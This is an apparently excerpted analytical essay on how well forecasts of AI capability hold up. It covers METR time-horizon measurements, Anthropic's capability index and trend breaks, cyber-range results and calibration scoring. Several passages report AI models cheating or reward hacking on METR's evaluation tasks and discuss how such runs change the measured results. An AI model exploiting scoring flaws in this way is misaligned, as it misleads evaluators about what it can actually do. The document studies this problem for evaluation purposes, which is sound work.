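OpenAI's two newer AI models were at less than half the bound. METR added a third, GPT-5.4, on April 10. The news site gentic.news reports 13 hours for it, which would be just below the bound, but the site is a weak source for this number. Its article also discusses reward hacking, in which an AI model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task, so the 13 hours may include successes that METR normally disallows.

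The table's first row gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 3.7 hours, although METR had measured 2 hours 42 minutes in November. (Donahue's list calls it GPT-5.1 but gives the Codex-Max release date.) The AI model had not changed, but in January 2026 METR switched to a larger task suite and new testing software, and re-estimated 14 of the 33 AI models it had previously measured. It left out the others because, for example, they were no longer publicly available or had been far from the frontier at release. Most new estimates lay within the old intervals, but those intervals were wide. GPT-5's estimate rose from 2 hours 17 minutes to 3 hours 23 minutes.

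The forecast and the outcome are therefore on different scales. The measured time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is 38% longer on the new suite, and that of GPT-5 is 48% longer. If the same factors apply to longer time horizons, the bound of 13 hours 25 minutes corresponds to between 18 and 20 hours on the new suite, which would put OpenAI's models even further below it than they appear. METR also found that time horizons since 2023 doubled every 131 days on the new suite, compared with every 165 days on the old one, so it would have projected faster growth if it had used the new suite from the start.

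Other companies' AI models came closer. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February, and METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March. That is above the original 13 hours 25 minutes, though perhaps below the converted bound. METR had made no forecast for Anthropic, and OpenAI's growth rate was a poor guide to how far the industry's best AI model would get in the same five months.

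The bound for OpenAI seems to have held, but this is weak evidence for the method, because a bound that holds only 70% of the time would probably pass a single check, as would one that holds 97.5% of the time. Outsiders also could not check the bound against OpenAI's unreleased models, which it was meant to cover, and METR has published no time horizon for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI did release.

### A prediction for Claude Mythos Preview

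Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in a system card on April 7, 2026, and Donahue published a forecast of its time horizon the same day. Donahue used Ho and colleagues' method, which converts a capability index into a time horizon. He calculated index scores from developers' published benchmark results and matched them with METR's time horizons for 19 AI models. Claude Mythos Preview scored 186.6, while the highest score among the 19 was 177.0, for Claude Opus 4.6.

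The main forecast was about 16 hours. It came from the 14 newest AI models, the earliest of which was OpenAI's o1-preview from September 2024. Donahue also tried other curves on all 19:

| AI models used | Curve | Typical leave-one-out error | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 newest | Straight line | 9% | 16.4 hours |
| 14 newest | Quadratic | 11% | 16.1 hours |
| All 19 | Straight line | 22% | 15.9 hours |
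| All 19 | Two joined straight lines | 18% | 16.8 hours |
| All 19 | Power law | 17% | 10.1 hours |
| All 19 | Sigmoid | 26% | 11.8 hours |
| All 19 | Quadratic | 32% | 27.1 hours |
| All 19 | Cubic | 23% | 7.7 hours |

Donahue calculated the leave-one-out error by removing one AI model, fitting the curve to the rest, predicting the missing time horizon and repeating this for every AI model. The typical error is the median. Most of these predictions fall between known points, so they are much easier than predicting an AI model beyond the end of the data. For example, the cubic fits the 19 known results more closely than any of the other five curves, but beyond them it bends downwards and puts Claude Mythos Preview below Claude Opus 4.6.

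Donahue also tested how much the straight line depended on which of the 14 AI models were in the fit. Across 1,000 random splits, each using 60% of the data, the median prediction was 17.8 hours, and 90% of the predictions were between 14.5 and 21.5 hours. That range shows how much the line moves but doesn't include how far a new AI model may lie from it. Applying the prediction interval formula for one new AI model to Donahue's 14 points gives a 90% interval from about 11.5 to 23 hours. This interval still assumes that the line stays straight beyond the data, and the eight predictions in the table cover a wider range, from 7.7 to 27.1 hours.

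The data already gave a reason to doubt forecasts that extended the line far beyond the AI models it was fitted to. If we refit the straight line to the 13 AI models other than Claude Opus 4.6, it predicts 8.3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, almost a third below the 12 hours that METR measured. Claude Opus 4.6 was 3.2 index points above the next-highest AI model. Claude Mythos Preview was 9.6 points above Claude Opus 4.6, so its forecast required extrapolating three times as far.

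Donahue named several other weaknesses. Developers' own benchmark results tend to be slightly higher than those of independent testers. Claude Mythos Preview scored near the maximum on many benchmarks, which made its index score uncertain. Predictions from single benchmarks ranged from 5.4 to 18.1 hours, with a median of 10.5, and varied even more than those from the index.

### Why the agreement confirms little

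METR published its result on May 8. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports an estimate of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Donahue's forecast of 16 hours looks almost exactly right. METR had tested the model in March, before Donahue made the forecast, but Donahue had not seen the result.

Seven of the eight predictions in Donahue's table fell inside METR's interval, which was wide enough to include both 9 hours and 50 hours. Only the cubic fell outside, and it was an implausible choice because the curve falls as AI models improve. METR's "at least 16 hours" also sets no clear upper limit. If the true value was 40 hours, METR's suite might have produced much the same result, and Donahue's forecast would have been less than half the true value.

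A forecaster could also have arrived at 16 hours knowing only Claude Mythos Preview's date. Claude Opus 4.6 came out on February 5 with a time horizon of 12 hours. Sixty-one days later, at the 131-day doubling time, the trend reaches 12 × 2^(61/131), or 16.6 hours. The benchmark results in the index therefore did not visibly improve the forecast. Showing that they help would require a case in which the index and the date-based trend gave clearly different predictions, and a measurement precise enough to tell which was right.

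METR also tested an early version, while the index score came from Anthropic's results for the version in its system card. If the final version was stronger, the forecast was for a slightly different model from the one METR measured. The comparison can't show how much this mattered.

### How much a measured time horizon can change

Only five of the 228 tasks in METR's suite take people 16 hours or more, so the strongest AI models have few failures that limit their estimated time horizons. As a result, the bootstrap, which repeats the estimate on 228 tasks drawn at random with repeats allowed, produces very wide intervals. If an AI model's only informative failures are on three of the longest tasks, each draw has about a 37% chance of omitting any given one of them and about a 5% chance of omitting all three. Draws that omit all three contain almost no failures to limit the estimate, so it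 can become enormous. The top of a 95% interval is the value that 2.5% of draws exceed, so these few draws can determine it.

The problem was visible before Claude Mythos Preview. In November 2025, METR calculated the time horizon of an imaginary AI model that matched the best real model on each task. It was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven faulty tasks, so a bound of 13 hours 25 minutes was close to the limit of what METR could then measure. The larger suite helped only briefly, and METR (2026) described it as nearly saturated in a February progress report.

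The published numbers also changed when METR corrected its curve fitting in March. The correction lowered recent time horizons the most, by up to 20%, which also reduced the slope of the trend. Donahue retrieved the data after the correction, but a forecaster who fitted the same line in February would have started from higher values and could have missed the May result without making a mistake.

The measurements could also be revised for other reasons. METR times people on most tasks, but Nguyen and Fithian count 29% for which it had to use an expert's estimate. Cotra says that long tasks are more likely to have estimated times, so the human times are least reliable for the tasks most needed to measure the newest AI models. METR also averages only successful human attempts. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, time horizons rose by 28–47%.

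The choice of curve adds further uncertainty. In a research note from March, METR found that capping task length at 8 hours lowered 50% time horizons by 10% to 15%, and suggested that the published 80% time horizons might be about 20% too low. METR thought results were unlikely to move outside their intervals under more flexible curves, which let a task's difficulty for AI differ from the time it takes a person. Nguyen and Fithian later fitted such curves, and their estimates fell outside METR's intervals for some AI models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. These were older models, so the current frontier was less affected, but the result shows that METR's intervals leave out some of the uncertainty about which curve to use.

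Running one task six times gives much less information about an AI model than running six different tasks of the same length, because a model that fails a task once will usually fail it again. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures. If the outcomes of repeated runs were independent given the length of the task, about 60% should have been.

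### When an AI model cheats

Cheating made little difference to the time horizon measured for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used another AI model to search 385 runs for signs of cheating, checked the 27 it flagged, and confirmed cheating in 14. Counting those 14 as successes would have raised the time horizon from about 2 hours 45 minutes to 3 hours 48 minutes, which is well inside the interval.

Seven months later, the result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on the same decision about how to count cheating. METR (2026) detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same basic scaffold. The technology news site eWeek (2026) reports a time horizon of 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. The higher figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its suite reliable. Tabbit (2026) lists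 a third treatment, which gives 71 hours with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Neither way of scoring runs in which an AI model cheats is clearly right. Counting them all as failures can underestimate the model, which might have been able to solve some of the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. A few changed scores matter so much because there are so few long tasks. Turning failures into successes removes some of the last evidence of the model's limits, leaving almost no data to determine where the fitted curve should begin to decline.

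The dispute over how to score cheating could even change whether METR's bound held. METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on June 26, 2026. If OpenAI had an equally capable AI model 60 days earlier, as METR's own shift allows, it had that model in late April, at the end of the period for which METR had projected a bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was below that bound under the scoring rule METR used for the forecast, but far above it under the other two. A forecast of a time horizon therefore has to specify in advance how cheating will be scored, or people can later choose the scoring rule that makes the forecast look right.

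### The imperfect reference standard

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare it with a reference standard, the best available way to find out who has the disease. Sometimes that means examining tissue under a microscope, which is usually reliable. For other diseases the reference standard is often wrong, and the comparison can then make the new test look better or worse than it is.

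Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia. A chest X-ray, the reference standard, detects 160 of them and wrongly indicates pneumonia in 40 of the 800 healthy patients. A new blood test is right about everyone. The X-ray is positive for 200 patients, but the blood test is positive for only 160 of them, so it seems to miss 20% of cases. Among the 800 patients with a negative X-ray, the blood test detects the 40 cases that the X-ray missed, and these look like false alarms. Researchers who treated the X-ray as correct would conclude that a perfect test detects 80% of cases and has a false alarm rate of 5%.

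If the blood test makes exactly the same mistakes as the X-ray, it agrees with the X-ray on all 1,000 patients and seems perfect, although it misses 40 people with pneumonia. Errors in the reference standard make a test look better if the test shares them and worse if it does not.

For a forecast of a number, such as a time horizon, we can estimate how much the first effect matters. If the forecast's error and the measurement's error are independent and average zero, their squares add up:

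expected squared miss = (forecast error)² + (measurement error)²

METR's interval of 8.5 to 55 hours implies a standard error of about 0.48 in natural logarithms. The 14-point line has a standard error of about 0.20 for one new AI model. The expected squared miss is then 0.04 + 0.23 = 0.27, and about 85% of it comes from uncertainty in the measurement. The forecast would typically miss the measured result by a factor of 1.7. If the forecasting method's standard error were twice as large, at 0.40, that factor would rise only to 1.9. Distinguishing a standard error of 0.20 from one of 0.40 would take roughly 60 independent comparisons, and METR has published time horizons for only a few dozen AI models since 2025.

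But METR says the errors in its time horizons are highly correlated, because every AI model attempts the same tasks. The errors also seem correlated in Donahue's data, since the interval for GPT-5 alone implies a standard error of about 0.32, yet the 14 time horizons scatter around the straight line by only about 0.17. If the tasks made every AI model look twice as capable as it is, Donahue's line and METR's next result would both be twice as high as they should be. The forecast would then match the result even though both were wrong.

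Predicting METR's next time horizon measurement is therefore easier than predicting what an AI model can do on a wider range of tasks. Cheating and saturated benchmarks could further strengthen the connection between index scores and time horizons. An AI model may get both a high index score and a long time horizon by exploiting flaws in scoring.

When medical researchers have no reliable reference standard, they may combine several imperfect tests, ask a panel of experts to review each patient's full record, or wait to see how the illness develops. They can also repeat the analysis under different assumptions about the standard's errors. METR's three results for GPT-5.6 Sol are an example of this last approach. A forecaster can use them to see how much of an apparent success or failure depends on the scoring, although they don't settle how capable the AI model is.

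### METR's measurements since then

METR's assessments of new AI models now resemble the expert panel. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit quickly, but could not find one. Claude Mythos 5 generally did better than an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and solved some tasks that no public AI model had solved before. In an open-ended research task, however, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue. METR called the results consistent with an advance roughly on trend, but because the tasks set no upper limit, they could hardly have ruled out a much larger advance.

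METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic when it assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. METR (2026) lists scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with an employee and background on earlier trends. METR ran only a small number of its own evaluations, over 10 business days. Combining these kinds of evidence makes the conclusion less dependent on one faulty test suite. But it also makes a numerical forecast harder to check, because METR's conclusion is a judgment and much of the evidence comes from Anthropic.

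In observations from September 23, published in November, METR (2026) described Claude Mythos 5.2 as a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks whose answers can be checked. METR based this mainly on information from Anthropic and strong results on a restricted version of NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR was uncertain whether Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research but thought it unlikely. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

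METR's November update extended the time horizon chart to about a working week, the level that Faisal reports for recent AI models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The old suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours, so it could not have supported such an estimate. METR extended the range partly by relying on estimates for most of the human times in the new suite, whereas it had timed people on most of the old tasks. This makes the scale less certain. ErnestScribbler considered a systematic error that shifts a time horizon by a factor of 2.3, which would put a 40-hour result anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

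AI models have also improved on tasks that depend on judgment. A year before the update by Kinniment and colleagues, METR had rated them "clearly below the bar" at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, have reached "borderline above the bar", though they still haven't produced a design that METR's staff found useful. OpenAI reported that its AI models do worse on real work from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

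These ratings are harder to extrapolate than a time horizon. The step from one verbal grade to the next has no numerical size, so forecasters cannot calculate a growth rate from it, and the suite contains only a few such tasks. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on this kind of work to remain difficult to establish.

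## What does it mean when a new AI model lands above the trend?

METR could establish little more about Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon than that it was at least 16 hours. A capability index showed more clearly how far the model was above the trend. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the index scores of eight of its record-setting models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6. The line rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored only 1.0 point above.

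A new AI model that lands above the trend can be ordinary scatter, since some models lie above any fitted line. It can also mark a lasting change in the trend. Regardless of the general trend, an AI model can be much further ahead in one dangerous domain, such as cyberattack, than its general score suggests.

The next forecast depends heavily on why the model scored above the trend. Suppose a developer wants to predict the score of an AI model due a year after Claude Mythos Preview. If Mythos Preview's high score was scatter, the new model should score 13.6 points above the trend line's April 2026 value. If Anthropic's models moved up once and then continued at the old pace, it should score 19.4 points above that value, and if the pace also doubled, 33 points above it. At the old pace, gains of those sizes would take 12, 17 and 29 months.

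### Anthropic's test for a bend in the trend

Anthropic calculates its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the index covers about 300 AI models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal ones. Few evaluations link the two sets of data, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's. For the trend, Anthropic uses only those of its models that set a new record, each in its best configuration.

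To see whether progress has sped up, Anthropic chooses a break in the series and fits one line to the results before it and another to the results after it:

before the break: score = a₁ + b₁t

after the break: score = a₂ + b₂t

slope ratio = b₂ / b₁

Here t is the release date in years. A slope ratio of 2 means that scores rose twice as fast after the break. Anthropic placed the break at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview and found ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the break at Claude Opus 4.6. The choice of break therefore determines whether the ratio is above or below 2, which matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research involves compressing two years of progress into one.

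The earlier slope is almost the same in both fits, so nearly all the difference comes from the later one. When the break is at Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview is the only result after it, so the later slope depends on one score and one date. If Claude Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, the figures in the Claude Opus 4.7 system card put Claude Mythos Preview's gain at about 8.1 points in 61 days. That is 48 points a year, or 3.6 times the earlier rate. If Anthropic had announced the same model two months later, the same gain would have been 24 points a year, or only 1.8 times the earlier rate.

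The score is also uncertain. Most of the benchmarks in the index are too easy for Claude Mythos Preview, and Anthropic says that a different reasonable selection could raise or lower its score. To estimate this uncertainty, Anthropic recalculates the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. In June this gave Claude Mythos Preview a score of 158.9, with a 95% interval from 156.2 to 162.8. The bottom of the interval is still about 3 points above the old line, so leaving out some of Anthropic's benchmarks does not remove the gap, though using a collection with a different emphasis might.

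### Why it matters when someone chooses the break

An analyst who looks for a break in the trend after seeing a surprising result will find one too often. Suppose an index rises by a constant 3 points per release on average, and single results scatter around that line with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The gain from one release to the next then has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. About 8% of the time, the gain will be 6 points or more, and progress will seem to have at least doubled.

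Putting the break one release earlier makes such false alarms much rarer. The later slope then comes from three results, its standard deviation is 1.1 points per release, and an apparent doubling happens about 0.2% of the time. If an analyst tries several breaks and reports the highest ratio, that ratio will therefore usually be based on very few results.

If a test wrongly signals a change 5% of the time, an analyst who repeats it after each of ten releases has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. Testing for three possible breaks in the trend at each release would raise the chance per release from 5% to 14% if the tests were independent, but the true figure is lower because they share most of their data.

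Scatter is still not a likely explanation for Claude Mythos Preview. In the example, a ratio of 4.3 would require a gain of 12.9 points, which is 4.7 standard deviations above the expected gain of 3. But the example does show that the size of the ratio is a poor estimate of how much faster later AI models will improve.

Another problem is that Anthropic counts only record-setting models, which can exclude evidence against a faster pace. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 were both on the old trend, but neither beat Claude Mythos Preview, so Anthropic left them out and the slope ratios did not change. Anthropic also left out Claude Opus 5. Its score of 162.1 was nominally the highest so far, but Anthropic considered it statistically indistinguishable from Claude Mythos 5's 161.3.

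A rule set in advance would avoid most of these choices, including the choice of a break. Before testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic could have fixed the list of benchmarks, fitted a line to the eight earlier models and calculated a prediction interval for the next model. If the eight releases were evenly spaced, the 95% interval would extend 3.1 times the scatter of single models around the line in each direction. A result 5.8 points above the line would fall outside the interval if that scatter were less than about 1.9 points.

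The rule would also have to specify which later models count. Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 2 points above the old line, if we take Claude Opus 4.8 to be exactly on it. The three Mythos models released by September averaged about 6 points above it. Someone who picks the group afterwards can argue for either a small change or a large one.

Anthropic ran one check that resembles a rule fixed in advance. It recalculated the index as of each past release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new AI model had looked like a break in the trend at the time. This is a good way to estimate how often the method gives false alarms, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few releases. With six past releases and no false alarms, for example, the true rate could still be as high as 39%.

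### A single jump or a faster pace?

A jump and a faster pace look the same after one result, but they lead to different predictions. After a single jump, new AI models should stay about 5.8 points above the old line. If the pace has doubled, the gap should widen by another 13.6 points a year.

Anthropic's later system cards fit a single jump better:

| AI model | System card | Score | 95% interval | Position relative to the old line |
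|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | 161.3 | 157.3 to 165.4 | Above by about as much as Claude Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 162.1 | 158.0 to 167.3 | Above, unlike earlier Opus models |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | 162.0 | 158.2 to 169.0 | Above by about as much as other recent Mythos models |

Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each card, so the rows are not on quite the same scale. In September, for example, Claude Mythos 5 scored 159.5. Within one card, Claude Mythos 5 scores 2.4 points higher than Claude Mythos Preview, and Claude Mythos 5.1 scores 2.5 points higher than Claude Mythos 5. The total gain is 4.9 points in 147 days, compared with 5.5 points at the old pace and 11 at double that pace.

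In July, Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". By September, it had concluded that Claude Mythos Preview represented a one-time upward shift in the whole trend line. The scores support this conclusion, but not decisively. If the errors in the first and last scores were independent, the standard error of the total gain would be about 3 points, and the gain expected from a doubled pace would be only about two standard errors from the observed gain. The errors probably partly cancel, because the models took many of the same benchmarks. The series also leaves out models that Anthropic never released, including two in its August 2026 risk report.

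METR found a higher rate when it investigated Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR calculated that AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic, because a single jump also raises the average pace over the period that contains it. Over one year, the old slope plus one jump of 5.8 points gives a gain of 19.4 points, 1.4 times the old rate. A line fitted to evenly spaced results with the jump in the middle would be steeper, at about 1.6 times the old rate. METR's central estimate is higher than that, but its interval extends at least that low. To find out whether the pace stayed faster after the jump, an analyst would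 have to fit the later models separately, and there are few of them.

### How analysts explained the jump

The cause of the jump would affect what to expect next, even if everyone agreed on its size. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research. Its staff interviewed the people involved, who said that AI models had given them no significant help. Anthropic also surveyed technical staff, who estimated on average that Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would speed up overall progress less than twofold, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Outsiders cannot check the main part of this argument, since Anthropic keeps the details of the research advances secret.

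METR thought AI had a larger role by the autumn. Bot Mutiny reports METR's guess that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration was due to AI, although other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. Much of the evidence for this is also secret, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, as METR explains in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The two judgments are compatible, because Anthropic's was about the work that led to Claude Mythos Preview and METR's was about the months after it.

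There is disagreement about whether Anthropic's models have crossed its early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the commentator Mowshowitz also objected to Anthropic's decision that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross it.

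Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found two more ordinary explanations most plausible. Claude Mythos Preview might be a fluke, perhaps because Anthropic was catching up with its competitors, or Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Claude Mythos Preview cost users about five times as much, which suggests a much larger model. A developer cannot repeat such an increase every few months, so if this explanation is right, the jump should be a single one.

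Todd also cites outside estimates that place Claude Mythos Preview on the trend in Epoch's public index. These estimates convert Anthropic's own scores to Epoch's scale, so the disagreement is partly about which models to compare it with. A model can be far ahead of its own company's earlier models and still be about where the trend across all companies would put the best model. When METR included all developers, the speed-up since October 2025 fell from 1.9 to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic's competitors tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

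Mowshowitz argued in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* that Claude Mythos Preview must be above trend because of its extra size, since Claude Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the line. A forecaster who accepted this would have used the old line for the next Opus model and a higher one for the next Mythos model. But Claude Opus 5 then scored about as far above the old line as the Mythos models, so the forecast for it would have been roughly 5 points too low. Size may still be the explanation, because developers can use a large AI model to help train a smaller one, but the miss shows how quickly a rule based on one or two results can fail.

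### When one domain moves differently

A capability index averages over many skills, so it can barely change even when one skill changes a lot. If cyber benchmarks had a twentieth of the weight in an index, an AI model that gained 20 points on them and nothing elsewhere would gain only about 1 point overall.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) used a separate index built from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. It put Claude Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The Mythos estimate is for the version that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April. An earlier version was close to GPT-5.5, which explains why some people saw little difference between the two companies' models.

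Whether Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capability moved further above trend than its general capability depends on which general index is used. On Anthropic's index, the model was five months ahead of trend, well within the interval for the cyber index. On Epoch's public index, outside estimates put it roughly on trend, so a forecast based on that index would have missed the whole cyber gain.

Even a cyber index combines different skills. Most benchmarks in Epoch's index test whether an AI model can exploit a known software weakness, and Epoch found a clear advance in this skill. The evidence on finding new weaknesses was harder to interpret. At 21 organisations, the number of newly published serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was also providing up to $100 million of free use to people searching for vulnerabilities, so the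 increase may reflect more searching rather than a better AI model. Claude Mythos Preview found only one minor vulnerability in curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already examined.

### How steady progress can look abrupt

The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. The weaknesses in each network form a chain of steps, and the model has to find and carry out the whole chain on its own.

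Epoch AI reports that on the Cooling Tower range, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three of ten attempts, while every other AI model succeeded in none. Ten attempts are too few to show how far apart the AI models are, because a model with a true success rate of 20% would fail all ten about 11% of the time.

A first success where all earlier AI models failed can look like a break in the trend, but steady progress can produce it too. Suppose a task has 30 steps, an AI model must complete all of them, and each step succeeds with probability p. The chance of completing the task is p³⁰:

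| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all 30 steps | Average number of steps before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.002% | 2.3 |
| 90% | 4% | 8.6 |
| 97% | 40% | 19.4 |
| 99% | 74% | 25.8 |

The failure rate per step falls by about two thirds from each row to the next, but the success rate for the whole task stays near zero and then rises quickly. Testers who ran the model that succeeds at 90% of steps ten times on the whole task would see no successes about 65% of the time, and might conclude that it was nowhere near able to do the task. After two more improvements of the same size, an AI model would complete the task in about three of every four attempts.

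The average number of completed steps gives earlier warning because it rises while complete successes are still rare. Epoch AI uses this measure for the institute's cyber ranges.

The calculation assumes that every step is equally hard, that failures are independent, and that one failure ends the attempt. Real attacks rarely meet these conditions. An AI model that detects a mistake can try again. If each step allows one independent second attempt, a 90% success rate per step becomes 99%, and the chance of completing the task rises from 4% to 74%. An AI model may also find a route that avoids a difficult step.

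The steps can also differ greatly in difficulty. If 29 of them each succeed 99.9% of the time and the other succeeds only 5% of the time, the chance of completing the task is again about 5%. Improving the 29 easy steps would barely raise that chance, and a trend in average step success would be of little use for predicting when the task becomes possible. The forecaster would need a separate forecast for the hard step.

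Even when the simple formula holds, it turns small errors into large ones. A forecast of 98% success per step gives a 55% chance of completing the task. If that forecast is one percentage point too high or too low, the true chance is 40% or 74%, respectively.

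## How can an overconfident forecast be recognised and corrected?

A forecast is overconfident if its range is too narrow or its probability is too close to 0% or 100%. A single miss does not prove overconfidence, because one in ten 90% intervals should miss, so recognising it requires a series of forecasts and their results. Medical statisticians have standard measures for such a series. Most of these also work for forecasts about AI models, although the series are much shorter.

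### Too low on average, or too extreme

ADNEX is a formula that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use it to demonstrate 32 measures of performance. Researchers had built ADNEX from data on 5,909 patients and later tested it on 894 others. Adding up the estimated risks of those 894 gives an expected total of about 350 cancers, but 434 of them had cancer. The ratio of observed to expected cases was 1.23, so the estimated risks were too low on average, even though ADNEX ranked patients well (its AUROC was 0.91). Statisticians call this kind of check calibration in the large. When a forecast is a number and not a probability, they use the average difference:

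calibration in the large = mean of (result − forecast)

The ideal value is zero. For time horizons, it makes sense to take logarithms first, so that forecasting 1 hour for a 2-hour result counts as the same error as forecasting 10 hours for a 20-hour result.

The calibration slope shows whether forecasts are too extreme. It is the number b in a straight line fitted to the results:

result = a + b × forecast

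The ideal slope is 1. If it is below 1, the forecasts are too spread out, so the highest tend to be too high and the lowest too low, even after correcting for the average error. This often happens when someone fits a complicated formula to too little data. When the forecasts are probabilities, statisticians replace each one with the logarithm of its odds and fit an S-shaped curve. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, close to ideal.

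Neither the ratio of observed to expected events nor the calibration slope is enough by itself. Riley, Archer and colleagues tested a formula for the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (2024). The ratio of observed to expected deaths was 1.01, which looks excellent, but the slope was only 0.72 because the formula overestimated risks above about 20%. A formula for breast cancer recurrence had the opposite problem, with a good slope of 1.10 but 27% more recurrences than expected.

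Here is a small invented case with five AI models from different developers:

| AI model | Forecast time horizon | Measured time horizon | Difference in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 hour | 4 hours | 2 |
| B | 2 hours | 4 hours | 1 |
| C | 4 hours | 8 hours | 1 |
| D | 8 hours | 16 hours | 1 |
| E | 16 hours | 16 hours | 0 |

The average difference is one doubling, so the forecaster underestimated AI models in general, and results were typically twice as long as forecast. Counted in doublings from one hour, the forecasts are 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the results are 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4. A line fitted to these points has a slope of 0.6. The forecaster therefore also exaggerated the differences between models, because when one forecast was twice as long as another, the result was on average only about 1.5 times as long (2^0.6).

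If the forecasts cover several years, the slope can look better than it should. Time horizons have grown from minutes to many hours, so almost any method that predicts growth will have a slope near 1. A stricter check compares predicted and actual growth since a developer's previous AI model.

### Scoring intervals

Coverage is the simplest check on intervals, but a forecaster can get perfect coverage by making the intervals uselessly wide. *QuantSightBench* (2026), a test of forecasts by AI models, gives the extreme example of an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity. A good scoring method therefore has to penalise both misses and width.

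The interval score does this. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain how to use it for forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths. For an interval from l to u and a result y,

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if y is inside the interval. α is the share of results that should fall outside, so for a 90% interval α is 0.1 and the distance is multiplied by 20. Lower scores are better. As with the pinball loss that Zhang and colleagues used, the penalties are unequal, so the best upper limit for a 90% interval is one that 5% of results exceed. The interval score is therefore proper, meaning that forecasters expect to score best by reporting what they believe.

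Suppose the forecaster in the example had given 90% intervals by dividing and multiplying each forecast by the same factor. Measured in doublings, the scores would be:

| Factor | Results inside | Width | Average penalty for misses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 of 5 | 1.2 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| 3 | 4 of 5 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 5 of 5 | 6.6 | 0 | 6.6 |

The narrowest intervals score worst. The widest contain every result but score worse than those based on a factor of 3, because the penalty for their extra width is larger than the penalty for the one result that the factor-of-3 intervals miss.

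Coverage and the interval score can also rank methods differently. Bracher and colleagues compared one-week-ahead influenza forecasts from two methods whose 80% intervals were about equally wide. One method's intervals contained 88% of the results and the other's contained all of them. The first method's coverage was closer to the stated 80%, but the second had the better interval score because no results fell outside its intervals.

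The interval score also depends on how far the result fell outside the forecast interval. In another example from Bracher and colleagues, two forecasts have 95th percentiles of 118 and 128, and the result is 190. If these were hospital beds, planners who used the higher forecast would have been somewhat better prepared, and that forecast gets a better interval-based score. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability given to the actual result. The lower forecast does better on this score because it was more spread out and gave 190 a slightly higher probability. Bracher and colleagues prefer interval-based scores for COVID-19, but say the logarithmic score may be more appropriate if a single badly wrong forecast would have severe consequences.

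### How little a short record proves

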